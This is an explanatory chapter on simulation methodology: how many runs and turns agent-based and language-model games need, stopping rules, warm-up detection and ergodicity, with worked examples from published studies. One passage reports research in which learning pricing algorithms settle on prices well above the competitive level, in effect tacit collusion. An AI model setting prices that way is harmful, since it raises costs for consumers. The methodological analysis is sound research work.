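Small numbers of runs were common long before language models. *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models* (Secchi and Seri, 2016) examined 69 articles with 75 simulation experiments, published between 2010 and 2013 in two simulation journals and four management journals. Only one article used a power analysis to choose the number of runs. Secchi and Seri could not work out the power of 19 of the experiments from the published text.

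For the others, they calculated it under two assumed effect sizes because the true effects were unknown. Their measure of effect size, f, is the standard deviation of the condition means divided by the standard deviation between runs. With two conditions, an f of 0.1 means that the two means differ by 0.2 standard deviations, and an f of 0.3 means that they differ by 0.6.

| Assumed effect | Mean power at the 5% level | Mean power at the 1% level |
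|---|---|---|
| Small (f = 0.1) | 53% | 42% |
| Medium (f = 0.3) | 84% | 78% |

If the effects were small, about half of the experiments were more likely to miss them than to find them, so a result of "no difference" was often very weak evidence that there was no effect. The published findings may still be right, since a study of a very large effect needs few runs.

Secchi and Seri argue that simulations should meet a stricter standard than laboratory experiments, 95% power at the 1% level, because the modeller controls everything and extra runs usually take little effort. In *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?*, Seri and Secchi (2017) give an example with three parameter settings and an effect size (f) of 0.25, which requires about 112 runs per setting instead of the 53 required by the usual targets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the stricter standard raises the number of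 runs from 91 to 205 for telling 50% from 70%, and from 385 to 873 for telling 50% from 60%.

The two researchers mention a discussion in which the simulation researcher Bruce Edmonds raised the concern that changing the thresholds for simulations looks arbitrary. They reply that the founders of the theory meant researchers to choose both error rates to suit the problem, and that some medical studies already aim for 90% power. This is a good defence of choosing thresholds deliberately, but it doesn't justify 95% power and a 1% significance level in particular. The argument that extra runs cost little is also weaker for language models. One run of the escalation game takes at least 126 model calls (eight nations and a narrator on each of 14 turns), so 873 runs would take about 110,000 calls per condition. Rivera and colleagues gave cost as a reason for not playing beyond 14 turns. For most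 games with language models, reaching 80% power for a difference that matters would be a big improvement.

### When to stop

The planning formula requires a value for σ, and the researcher may not trust her estimate. Several stopping rules avoid this problem by using the results so far to determine whether more runs are needed.

A common rule for choosing the number of runs uses the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The researcher computes it for larger and larger sets of runs and stops when it no longer changes by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose it is 0.31 after 10 runs, 0.24 after 50, 0.19 after 200 and still 0.19 after 500. With a tolerance of 0.01, 200 runs are enough. The rule works badly when the mean is close to zero, as it may be for a change in a score, because small changes in the mean then change the ratio a lot.

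*Consistency analysis* compares whole sets of runs with one another. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe it for simulations of tumour growth:

1. Make 20 sets of one run each, 20 sets of five runs, and likewise 20 sets each of 50, 100 and 300 runs, for a total of 9,120 runs under the same parameter setting.
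2. For each size, compare the first set with each of the other 19. The A-measure is the probability that a random run from one set has a higher value than a random run from the other, with ties counting half. Identical sets score 0.5, and a score below 0.5 counts as its mirror image, so 0.4 becomes 0.6.
3. Choose the smallest size at which all 19 scores are at most 0.56.

The threshold of 0.56 corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.2, the conventional limit for a small effect. Hamis and colleagues warn against adopting this threshold blindly.

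A more basic weakness of the method is that the A-measure depends only on the order of the results, and the results of two sets of runs from the same game fall into a random order whatever the game is. For any outcome measure without ties, the method's answer therefore doesn't depend on how variable the game is. It will usually be 300 runs and sometimes 100, so a researcher could skip the 9,120 runs and make 300.

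The newest of these rules is the Ω (omega) test. Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose it as a common standard for all simulation studies:

1. Make at least 30 runs.
2. For each outcome measure, divide the variance by the mean and multiply by 100.
3. Add one run and calculate the number again.
4. Stop when the change has stayed below a threshold Ω for Q runs in a row, for every outcome measure.

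They write that runs beyond this point yield no new insight, and that there is even a case for dropping statistical tests altogether. They do not set values for Ω and Q.

The rule is easy to test on a game that ends in war about half the time. If the researcher records war as 1 and peace as 0, the variance divided by the mean is roughly the share of peaceful runs. Each new run moves this share by about 50/n percentage points. With Ω = 1 and Q = 10, the changes become small enough after about 50 runs, and the study stops at about 60.

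At that point the 95% interval for the war rate still extends almost 13 points in each direction. With 60 runs per condition, a comparison would have only a 20% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, for which the planning formula gives 385 runs per condition. The estimate has stopped moving because one run among 60 carries little weight, which would be true in any game. The change caused by one more run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The estimate therefore stabilizes long before it becomes precise, and the rule doesn't account for the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect.

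The Ω test also depends on the unit of measurement. If the researcher records war as 100 instead of 1, the variance becomes 10,000 times as large and the mean only 100 times, so each change is 100 times as large. The same game now needs about 5,000 runs instead of 50 before the changes fall below the same Ω. (The coefficient of variation doesn't have this defect, because the standard deviation and the mean grow together.)

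Stopping at a target interval width avoids these problems. The researcher chooses a precision, ± h, makes about 30 runs, and uses their standard deviation, s, to estimate the total needed as (1.96 × s/h)². She then adds runs in batches until the interval is narrow enough. A prosperity score with a standard deviation of 8.2 and a target of ± 2 points takes about 65 runs. A war rate near 50% with a target of ± 10 points takes 97. To compare two conditions, she should apply the target to the interval for the difference, which takes twice as many runs in each condition.

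This rule can also fail. If the first few runs happen to agree, the interval is too narrow and the study stops too soon, so the rule needs a minimum number of runs. For rare events, the exact upper limit should replace the usual interval.

Researchers must not confuse this with stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant. Someone who tests after every ten runs, up to 100, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will report a false positive in about 19% of studies instead of 5%. An interval's width, unlike a p-value, doesn't depend on which condition is ahead, so watching it doesn't favour either result. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the width depends slightly on the rates themselves, but with a sensible minimum this hardly matters.)

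### The objection that enough runs make anything significant

Some modellers reject significance tests for simulations. White, Rassweiler and colleagues took this position for ecology in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (2014), and Lofgren and colleagues take it for simulations in general. A modeller can get more runs by leaving the computer on for another week, whereas a biologist who needs more animals has to find and pay for them. Because statistical power grows with the number of runs, a modeller can make almost any difference significant by adding runs. About 39,000 runs per condition are enough to distinguish a war rate of 50% from one of 51%.

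The objection is slightly overstated, because if two conditions are truly identical, 5% of studies will find a significant difference no matter how many runs they contain. But two parameter settings in a simulation are almost never identical. In the governance study, the program computes the agents' autonomy from their exposure to persuasion rather than observing it, and the governed condition reduces exposure by design. Some difference in autonomy was therefore certain before the first run, and little could be learned by testing whether one exists. Similarly, any change in a prompt will shift a language model's probabilities at least a little.

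A confidence interval estimates how large the difference is. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that a difference in the war rate matters if it is at least 10 percentage points. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, the difference is statistically significant but negligible. If it runs from −8 to 28 points, the difference is not significant but could still be large, so the study needs more runs. Adding runs narrows the interval around the true difference and cannot make a trivial difference look important.

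When results are reported with intervals, too many runs waste money but don't mislead anyone. Secchi and Seri found experiments with 5,000 to 10,000 runs and consider such studies less reliable than well-calibrated ones, because trivial effects become statistically significant along with important ones. This is a good reason not to judge importance by p-values, but it doesn't justify using fewer runs, since 10,000 runs estimate both kinds of effect better than 100 would. Researchers studying games between language models often have only five or ten runs per condition, so having too many is still mostly a theoretical problem for them.

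The reply depends on researchers deciding how large a difference matters before they see the results, because otherwise they can call whatever they find important. Seri and Secchi suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval for the effect size, which is a cautious choice when an earlier study has measured the same effect. Without such a study, researchers have to use their own judgement, which is easier for some outcome measures than for others. Most people have a view on whether ten more wars in every hundred runs would matter, but it is much harder to say whether five more points of "universal prosperity", as scored by a jury of language models, would matter.

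## Telling an opening phase from a settled state

More runs cannot make up for too few turns. A slower version of the earlier two-company example shows how misleading an early average can be.

Take a group of agents that either cooperates or doesn't. A group that cooperates stops with a probability of 0.02 per turn, and a group that has stopped resumes with a probability of 0.01. Every run starts with cooperation. If p_t is the probability that the group cooperates in turn t, then

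p_(t+1) = 0.98 × p_t + 0.01 × (1 − p_t) = 0.01 + 0.97 × p_t

A probability of 1/3 stays the same under this rule, and any distance from 1/3 shrinks by 3% per turn. Since p starts at 1,

p_t = 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.97^t

| Turn | Expected cooperation in this turn | Average over all turns so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 48% | 67% |
| 138 | 34% | 49% |
| Long run | 33% | 33% |

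With 1,000 runs of ten turns, a typical 95% interval for the last turn goes from 80% to 85%. With 100,000 runs, it is only half a percentage point wide. Both intervals are correct for turn 10 but about 50 percentage points away from the long-run value.

Statisticians call the early part of a run, when behaviour still depends on the starting position, the *transient* or warm-up. Here, expected cooperation takes 138 turns to come within one percentage point of its long-run value. An average over the whole run takes about 2,156 turns to come that close, because it still includes the cooperative opening. If a researcher discards the first 138 turns, the average of the remaining turns is within a point from the start. Groups keep switching between cooperating and not cooperating even in the stationary state, where a spell of cooperation lasts 50 turns on average and a spell without it lasts 100.

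She could estimate the probabilities of stopping and resuming from short runs, then use them to calculate the long-run rate. But groups resume only about once in 120 ten-turn runs, so her estimate would rest on very few events. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities depend only on the present state. That may not be true of a language model that sees the whole history in its prompt, and by turn 100 that history is longer than any in a ten-turn run.

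### Games that never settle, or only seem to

Suppose a group that stops cooperating never resumes. The breakdown is then an *absorbing state*, one the game cannot leave, and cooperation eventually falls to zero instead of 33%. But in turn 10, the expected cooperation rate is 81.7% if groups never resume and 82.5% if they can, and telling the two games apart by these rates would take about 37,000 runs of each. By turn 200 the rates are 2% and 33%, and 30 runs of each are enough.

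In *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025) found a similar problem in a published simulation of a territorial bird species. The original analysis covered 22 years, discarded the first two and averaged over ten runs. It showed the population declining smoothly as the survival probability fell. But extinction in this model can take much longer than two years, so the averages included populations that were still dying out. With a longer warm-up, the results instead showed a sharp threshold at a survival probability of 97%, below which the birds died out and above which they persisted.

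Some games cycle. If two companies each copy the other's last move, a single attack makes them alternate, with the first attacking on odd turns and the second on even turns. The first company looks twice as aggressive as the second in a three-turn run, but they look equally aggressive in a four-turn run. Averages over complete cycles are stable, even though each company's probability of attacking alternates from turn to turn.

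In other games, such as the AGI race, average capital never settles because the capital that companies invest at 10% keeps compounding. A company's share of total capital, or its growth rate, may still settle, and would then be a better outcome measure.

Games are most misleading when they stay in one pattern for a very long time before leaving it. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation of social norms in which 20 agents can defect, which benefits them and harms the others, and can punish defectors they see, which lowers their own score. In one version, the metanorms game, they also punish agents who don't punish a defector they saw. After each generation of four rounds, the program copies the more successful strategies, with occasional random mutations. Axelrod made five runs of 100 generations, and the norm against defection was firmly in place at the end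 of all five.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's game and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm held in almost every run, as he had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When hardly anyone defects, agents that wouldn't punish a defector are rarely caught, so willingness to punish can decline without penalty until defecting becomes advantageous again. A thousand runs of only 100 generations would have given a precise estimate that supported Axelrod's conclusion, because they would have ended before the norm usually collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo don't blame him, since the computing power they used was not available in 1986.

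### Why one very long run is not enough

The starting position of the metanorms game eventually stops affecting play, because mutation can turn any combination of strategies into any other. The game is *ergodic*, meaning that a single long enough run passes through every pattern in the right proportions, so the average over that run's turns equals the average over many runs.

Without mutation, the game would lose this property. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, any state in which all players follow the same strategy would then be absorbing, and the starting position would affect the result however long the game ran. Each agent has 64 possible strategies, so the game would have at least 64 possible endings, and even an infinitely long run would reach only one of them.

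*Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2020) describes a market model that can end in two ways. Two traders repeatedly bet on an event with a probability of 0.45. One believes the probability is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.5. The price of a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens serves as the market's forecast. Depending on how the early bets turn out, one trader ends up with all the money, and the price then stays at that trader's belief. An outside observer reports the price with random errors, which makes it harder to see that the price has settled.

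A single run of about 34,000 turns gave an average price of 0.498, while 2,604 shorter runs gave 0.426. The difference implies that about three quarters of the runs settled at 0.5 and one quarter at 0.2. The long run alone gives no sign of the second ending, and an interval computed from its turns would be narrow and centred on 0.5. The average of 0.426 is also a poor summary, because no run settles at that price.

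Schwartz and Kirstein (2022) write in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* that modellers of financial markets often simply presume ergodicity. When a game runs for 50 turns, each run shows one pattern and the researcher needs many runs to see the others. This holds whether the game is truly non-ergodic or would leave its pattern after 100,000 turns.

### Finding the end of the transient

The most popular tool among modellers is Welch's plot:

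1. Make several runs of equal length and average the outcome measure over the runs, turn by turn.
2. Smooth the curve by averaging each turn with its neighbours, and plot it.
3. Discard the turns before the curve becomes flat. If it never does, make longer runs.

Judging flatness by eye is unreliable when there are few runs. With ten runs of the two-state game, the 95% margin of error in turn 10 is about ±24 points, which is larger than the entire fall from 100% to 82%. The average can also stay flat while individual runs change. If support for a treaty starts at 50% and ends at either 0% or 100% with equal probability, the average is 50% throughout. Plotting the individual runs alongside their average reveals these changes.

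The *marginal standard error rule* (MSER) replaces the eye with a calculation. For a series of n turns, the researcher tries out different numbers of discarded turns, d, and computes

MSER(d) = (sum of squared distances of the remaining values from their mean) / (n − d)²

One way to choose how many opening turns to discard is to add up the squared deviations of the remaining scores from their mean, divide by the square of the number of remaining scores, and pick the cutoff with the lowest result. Discarding unusual opening scores reduces the sum, but each discarded turn also reduces the divisor, so discarding too many raises the result. For scores of 90, 70, 50, 52, 48, 51, 49 and 50, the result is 24.4 with nothing removed, 7.2 without the first turn, 0.28 without the first two and 0.40 without the first three, so the rule discards two turns. A few similar scores at the end of a series can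 produce a misleadingly low result, so the search usually stops at the halfway point. If the lowest result is at that limit, the series is probably too short.

The rule cannot detect changes that have not happened by the end of a run. In the two-state game, 82% of ten-turn runs contain only cooperation. All values in such a run are identical, so the result is already zero with nothing removed, and the rule finds no transient. The rule works better on the average of many runs, where the steady decline moves the lowest result to the limit of the search.

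With *batch means*, the researcher cuts one long run into equal blocks and averages each block. Once the blocks are much longer than the time over which earlier turns affect later ones, their averages behave like independent draws. Vandin and colleagues use this to estimate the warm-up automatically. Their program, MultiVeStA, starts with 128 blocks of 16 turns and ignores the first four blocks. It tests whether the remaining averages follow a bell curve and whether the correlation between neighbouring blocks is below a set limit. If either test fails, the program doubles the length of the run and of the blocks and tries again. When both succeed, it counts everything up to that point as warm-up.

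The batch means method needs at least 2,048 turns, far more than most games between language models last. In the two-state game, the averages of neighbouring 16-turn blocks have a correlation of 0.73, and blocks must be about 200 turns long to bring the correlation below 0.1. Batch means also can't show that a game has a second possible ending, because all the blocks come from the same run.

For short games, a better test is to start one set of runs with cooperation and another with conflict, then compare them turn by turn. In the two-state game, the gap between the sets in turn t is 0.97^t, which is still 74 percentage points in turn 10. Ten runs from each start would detect this gap in about 90% of studies, so the researcher would know that her ten-turn game has not settled, but not where it will settle. With language models, she can set the start by putting a history of peace or war into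 the first prompt.

If the two sets do meet, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a third starting position might lead elsewhere, and both sets might have entered the same long-lived pattern, as most random starts did in the metanorms game. Runs from the same start can also end differently by chance. In the two-trader market, both traders began every run with the same wealth, yet the runs ended in two different ways.

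The Wald–Wolfowitz test can check a long run for a lasting trend. It divides the run into windows, marks each window's average as above or below the overall average, and counts the streaks of equal marks. Ten windows above and ten below should form about 11 streaks if their order is random, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the first ten are all above and the last ten all below, there are only two streaks, which is strong evidence of a trend. The spread can still be changing when the mean is steady, so the researcher has to test each property she wants to use. The test has little power with few windows, and it misses a cycle that fits exactly into one window.

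To test for ergodicity, the researcher uses the same idea to compare the averages of windows from one long run with those of equally long stretches from many separate runs. She sorts all the averages by size and counts the streaks of consecutive averages from the same source. Few streaks mean that the two sources differ. She has to remove the transient from the separate runs first, because otherwise a slow start will look like a second settled state.

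MultiVeStA checks ergodicity in two steps. It compares the mean of one long run with the mean of many runs, and then tests whether the averages of the many runs form a single bell curve. The second step is needed because the two means can agree even when runs settle into different states. If a game can end at 0, 50 or 100 with equal probability and the long run ends at 50, the means agree, but the run averages form three clusters. In the two-trader market, both steps gave a warning. In a version where both traders survive, the two means differed by less than 0.001 and the second step gave no warning. Neither step can detect an ending so rare that no run reached it.

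### A warm-up of 90,000 turns that was too short

MultiVeStA is a tool for *statistical model checking*. The researcher specifies the quantity to estimate and the precision she needs, and the program calculates how many runs to make and how long they must be. The simulation only has to be able to restart with a new seed, advance by one turn, and return a value.

Vandin and colleagues re-examined a simulated prediction market that Kets and colleagues had published in 2014. Its three traders put the probability of an event at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Each mostly follows the market price and gives their own belief only 1% of the weight, so wealth moves between them very slowly. Kets and colleagues made 1,000 runs of 100,000 turns and discarded the first 90,000 turns of each. Their results suggested that all three traders could keep some wealth in the long run. Bottazzi and Giachini later proved that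 at most two can.

When the true probability is 0.6, the wealth shares are:

| Trader's belief | After discarding 90,000 turns | With the automatic warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.8 | 39.2% | 33.2% |

The automatic warm-up lasted more than 4 million turns. Because the program doubles the run after each failed test, this may be up to twice what the market needs, but 90,000 turns were clearly too few. The simulation had more and longer runs than anyone could afford with language models, yet its results still counted an agent that was slowly going broke as a survivor.

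The price would not have shown this, because in this market it equals the wealth-weighted average of the three beliefs, which is 0.600 in both columns. Different outcome measures can settle at very different speeds in the same run, so each needs its own check.

Kets and colleagues also concluded that the average price matches the true probability. But they had used the middle 90% of the 1,000 run averages as their confidence interval, which confuses the standard deviation with the standard error and makes the interval about 32 times too wide. With correct intervals, small but systematic deviations appeared, and they remained after the longer warm-up. The corrected figures are convincing because the mathematical solution confirms them, but games between language models have no such solution.

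### One language model among 320 agents

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, applied MultiVeStA to a simulation that contains a language model. They used Schelling's segregation model, with about 320 agents from two groups on a grid of 400 cells. An agent was "happy" if at least 70% of its neighbours belonged to its own group, and otherwise it moved to a random empty cell. In the second version, one agent used a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to classify its neighbours from short sentences such as "Sky is beautiful". The other agents used the ordinary rule.

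The program ran a conventional version and a version with a single language-model agent 20 times each, for 60 turns per run, and compared the share of happy agents turn by turn. The share rose from about 65% to almost 100% in both versions, with no significant difference between them. The 20 conventional runs took about 2 seconds, and the 20 runs with the language-model agent took 8,917 seconds.

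Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model does not change the dynamics. That is plausible for an agent that does a simple sorting task correctly, and they had ruled out two smaller models that failed preliminary tests. But one agent in 320 directly accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the outcome measure. The program allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide, so the comparison could only have detected an effect that spread to many other agents.

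It also analyzed only the transient phase, and the running time helps explain why. Each call to the model took about 7.3 seconds, so the first 2,048 turns of the automatic warm-up test would take about four hours for one run with one such agent. If all 320 agents used the model one after another, those turns would take 55 days. A warm-up of 4 million turns, as in the prediction market, would take almost a year even with one agent. For games in which every player is a language model, comparing opposite starts is usually the only practical check.

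### When the opening is the subject

Scores in the escalation game of Rivera and colleagues were higher at the end than at the start, so fourteen days were too short to show a settled state. But a crisis may well be over by then. A researcher who wants to know how likely a nuclear strike is within two weeks of an invasion should simulate two weeks and keep every day, because discarding the early days as a warm-up would remove part of the period she wants to study.

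Her result then depends on the starting position, so she has to justify that position as carefully as the rules of the game. She also needs enough runs for each turn she discusses. Pangallo and colleagues show this with a simulation of a Native American settlement in Arizona between the years 800 and 1350. With 15 runs, the simulated population between 1050 and 1150 seemed compatible with the archaeological record because the confidence intervals were very wide. Using MultiVeStA, they made between 100 and 600 runs for those years and found a clear mismatch. They needed fewer than 20 runs for the quiet first century.

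Galan and Izquierdo point out that short and long runs are suited to different questions. A short run can show whether metanorms delay the collapse of a norm, but only a long one can show whether they prevent it. Some researchers might argue that only the transient ever matters, since real societies change too quickly for any fixed set of rules to reach its long-run state. Galan and Izquierdo consider this reasonable in some cases, but they note that many models never define how much real time a turn represents, so nobody can say whether 100 generations is a short or a long time.

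## How long agents take to settle, if they settle at all

A hundred turns are plenty for some games and far too few for others, because players change their behavior at different speeds. In the 1990s, economists worked out some of the slowest cases using games with more than one strategic equilibrium.

### Waiting for enough errors

In a simple game, ten AI companies decide every turn whether to share their safety research, and each then deals with a random other company. A company that keeps its research secret always earns 2 points. One that shares earns 3 if its partner also shares and nothing if it doesn't. Universal sharing and universal secrecy are both Nash equilibria. If everyone shares, a company that switches to secrecy earns 2 instead of 3, and if everyone keeps secrets, a company that switches to sharing earns nothing instead of 2.

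Suppose each of ten companies shares if more than two thirds of the group shared in the last turn, the threshold above which sharing is the better choice. In 5% of turns, a company errs and does the opposite. If three companies err in the same turn, 70% of the group has still shared, and sharing remains the better choice. If four err, only 60% have shared, and secrecy becomes the better choice for every company from the next turn. The group then returns to sharing only if at least seven companies err in the same turn.

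Ten companies have about a 0.1% chance of making four or more errors in a turn, so a period of sharing lasts about 970 turns on average. A period of secrecy lasts about 12 million turns. In the long run, secrecy is the better choice in 99.99% of turns, although every company would earn more if they all shared.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved a general version of this in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), for symmetric games with two choices and two such equilibria. As errors become rarer, the players spend almost all their time in the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose choice earns more against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. Here it is secrecy, which earns 2 against such a partner, while sharing earns 1.5. Peyton Young published a similar result the same year for players who see only a sample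 of recent play.

These theorems describe the long run, which can be very far away:

| Companies | Errors that end sharing | Average wait (turns) | Errors that end secrecy | Average wait (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 | 7 | 12 million |
| 20 | 7 | 29,000 | 14 | 56 trillion |
| 40 | 14 | 240 million | 27 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The wait grows exponentially with group size because a fixed share of the group has to err in the same turn, and each additional error required makes that much less likely. Rarer errors also lengthen the wait. With an error rate of 1% instead of 5%, ten companies would keep sharing for about 500,000 turns.

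If a researcher runs this game for 50 turns, sharing lasts to the end in 95% of the runs that start with it, and secrecy lasts in nearly all of the runs that start with secrecy. Both sets of runs look settled, but the starting position determines which equilibrium she sees.

Glenn Ellison showed, also in 1993, that the wait can be short if players respond only to their neighbours. Suppose 40 companies form a ring and each deals only with the two next to it. A company with one secretive neighbour expects 1.5 points from sharing, so it becomes secretive too. Two adjacent companies that become secretive by mistake in the same turn therefore keep each other secretive and convert one more company on each side every turn. Such a pair appears about once every 11 turns, and secrecy takes another 19 turns to spread round the ring. The whole change takes about 30 turns instead of 240 million, and a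 larger ring only gives it more places to begin. The necessary horizon can therefore depend far more on who interacts with whom than on the number of agents.

Whether secrecy wins also depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. If companies in a secretive group tried sharing in 30% of turns, while companies in a sharing group slipped into secrecy in only 5%, sharing would be the better choice in 91% of turns. Language models don't err evenly, since many lean towards cooperation, so a researcher can't assume that the risk-dominant equilibrium will win.

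### Algorithms that learn to set prices

Research on pricing algorithms shows how long a study can be when the players start with no knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let simple learning programs compete as sellers. In the basic version, two sellers choose among 15 prices, and each sees both prices from the previous turn, which makes 225 possible situations. Each program keeps an estimate of long-term profit for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all, and corrects one estimate after each turn. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes.

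The economists made 1,000 runs for each parameter setting. They counted a run as settled only when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 turns in a row, and they stopped any run that hadn't settled after a billion turns. Runs typically took hundreds of thousands of turns to settle. Part of that time depends on how long the programs are designed to keep trying many random prices, because they can't settle while they are still doing so.

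The programs generally settled on prices well above the competitive level. To find out what supported these prices, the economists forced one program to undercut the other. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This pattern is much better evidence of a strategic equilibrium than a stable price alone, because it shows what happens to a player that deviates.

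Whether such slow learning matters for real markets is disputed. Half a million turns would take almost 1,400 years if sellers changed their prices once a day, and nearly a year if they changed them every minute. Critics object that no firm would wait that long, and that the market would change in the meantime. Defenders reply that a firm can finish training its program in a simulation before using it to set real prices.

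The reply is reasonable, but two programs that learned together for half a million turns have adjusted to each other, whereas two firms would probably train their programs separately. The experiment therefore has to test whether separately trained programs still keep prices high when they first meet, and a fairly short run could be enough for that.

### Ten times as many turns in the commons

Language models are already trained when a game starts, and their parameters don't change during a run. Researchers might therefore expect them to settle much faster than pricing programs, and researchers usually keep the runs short. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses 20 turns, on the grounds that this is long enough for conditional strategies to appear. GovSim, a widely used game about a shared resource, usually has a limit of 12 turns, each representing a month,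 as in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, extended GovSim to 120 turns. Five agents share a pool of up to 100 units. Each turn, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100 units. Together they can therefore take 50 units a turn, ten each, indefinitely. If the pool falls below five units, it collapses and the run ends. Three scenarios use the same arithmetic but describe the resource as a lake with fish, a public pasture or a river that factories pollute.

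All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the researchers compared seven ways of prompting it to reason. In their own method, each agent works out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource. In the 12-turn version, with 50 runs per scenario, the resource lasted for 99% of the turns in the lake scenario, 72% in the pasture and 84.5% in the river under this method. The next best method reached 84%, 50% and 44%.

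In the lake scenario, the new method kept its lead over 120 turns. Groups using it kept the pool full until the last few turns and then emptied it, which is sensible when the game is about to end. The pools of the two strongest rival methods collapsed earlier. But in the other two scenarios, half of the new method's runs had ended by turn 12 (pasture) and turn 28 (river).

A constant risk of collapse per turn fits these figures well. If half of all runs end by turn 28, the risk is about 2.4% per turn, and the average pool should survive for 88% of a 12-turn game, close to the measured 84.5%. For the pasture, the same calculation gives a risk of 5.6% per turn and an expected survival of 74%, against a measured 72%. At these rates, only about 5% of the river groups and 0.1% of the pasture groups would survive for 120 turns. A score of 84.5% after 12 turns is therefore compatible with almost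 certain collapse later.

The agents' written reasoning shows how the collapse happens. In ordinary turns they divide the sustainable half of the pool by the number of agents, but in a single turn they divide the whole pool, and nothing is left to regrow. As far as these figures show, the mistake doesn't become rarer with practice, and one mistake is enough because collapse is an absorbing state. Yuan and colleagues write that the lead they measured over 12 turns is a lower bound on the lead in a longer game. That is fair for the lake, but in the pasture and the river the longer game mainly shows that the best method fails too. They don't report how many 120-turn runs they made, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

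### Ten, twenty and thirty turns of teamwork

More turns can also help agents that start badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten copies of a model a shared job. Each agent holds some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks that each need four pieces. Agents can ask one another for pieces and send them without penalty, and their instructions are to maximize the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, always sends and submits immediately sets a ceiling of 100 finished tasks in ten turns, 204 in twenty and 314 in thirty.

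The main experiment had 20 turns and five runs per model, and the researchers repeated it with 10 and 30 turns. The table converts the number of finished tasks into shares of the ceiling:

| Model | 10 turns | 20 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 41% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 37% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% |
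| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was first and GPT-4.1-mini last at every length, but the order in between was less stable. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was second with 10 turns, fourth with 20 and second again with 30. OpenAI's o3 improved the most, finishing 15 tasks in 10 turns and 80 in 30, while the number of messages it sent per finished task fell from 44 to 19.

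Yadav and colleagues suggest that extra turns let o3 overcome its early failures to coordinate. That may be right, but the game also gets easier over time. An agent that sends a piece of information keeps a copy, so information spreads and later tasks require fewer requests. For a model that shares reluctantly, this could account for much of the improvement even if the model doesn't change how it plays. When the program answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling in 20 turns, so it was able from the start to do what the game required besides answering requests.

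DeepSeek-R1's figures contradict their claim that the strongest models, including DeepSeek-R1, kept a stable share of the ceiling. It finished 84 tasks in 20-turn runs and 215 in 30-turn runs. If these were stages of one typical run, the agents would have finished 131 tasks in the last ten turns, while the ceiling rose by only 110. The 20-turn and 30-turn runs must therefore have gone differently from early on. Chance is one possible reason, since the 95% interval for 20 turns extends 31 tasks in each direction. The prompt is another, because it states the total number of turns.

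Comparing separate sets of runs with different lengths can't show how play develops. To find out whether o3 improves with practice, a researcher should count the tasks finished in turns 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30 of the same runs. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest.

### Slow changes in quantity competition

In some games agents hardly experiment. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* includes a repeated market game in which each agent chooses a quantity, and a larger total quantity reduces what everyone earns per unit. The paper reports that agents prompted to maximize their profit over all turns "tend to change their actions very slowly". They explored cautiously, and their behaviour depended on their random first choices.

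The paper gives no figures for this slowness, and the one game it traces turn by turn was fairly quick. Two agents each chose a quantity and earned that quantity times the difference between 15 and their combined quantity. Both began at 5, the Nash equilibrium, where each earned 25. One lowered its quantity to 4 in the second turn, the other followed, and by the fifth turn both were at 3.75, which maximizes their joint profit and earns each about 28.

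Still, cautious exploration would be a serious problem for anyone waiting for an equilibrium. The pricing programs are designed to try random prices, and the theory of Kandori and colleagues relies on errors to move players from one equilibrium to another. An agent that rarely tries anything new can stay near its first choice for a whole run. Its actions would be stable because it never found out whether another action has a higher payoff. If the first choice is random, agents may also settle on different actions in different runs.

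### A fixed policy can look like an equilibrium

The collective-risk study by Huynh and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether language models adapt to a game's incentives. In its ten-turn game, each of the six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool each turn. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

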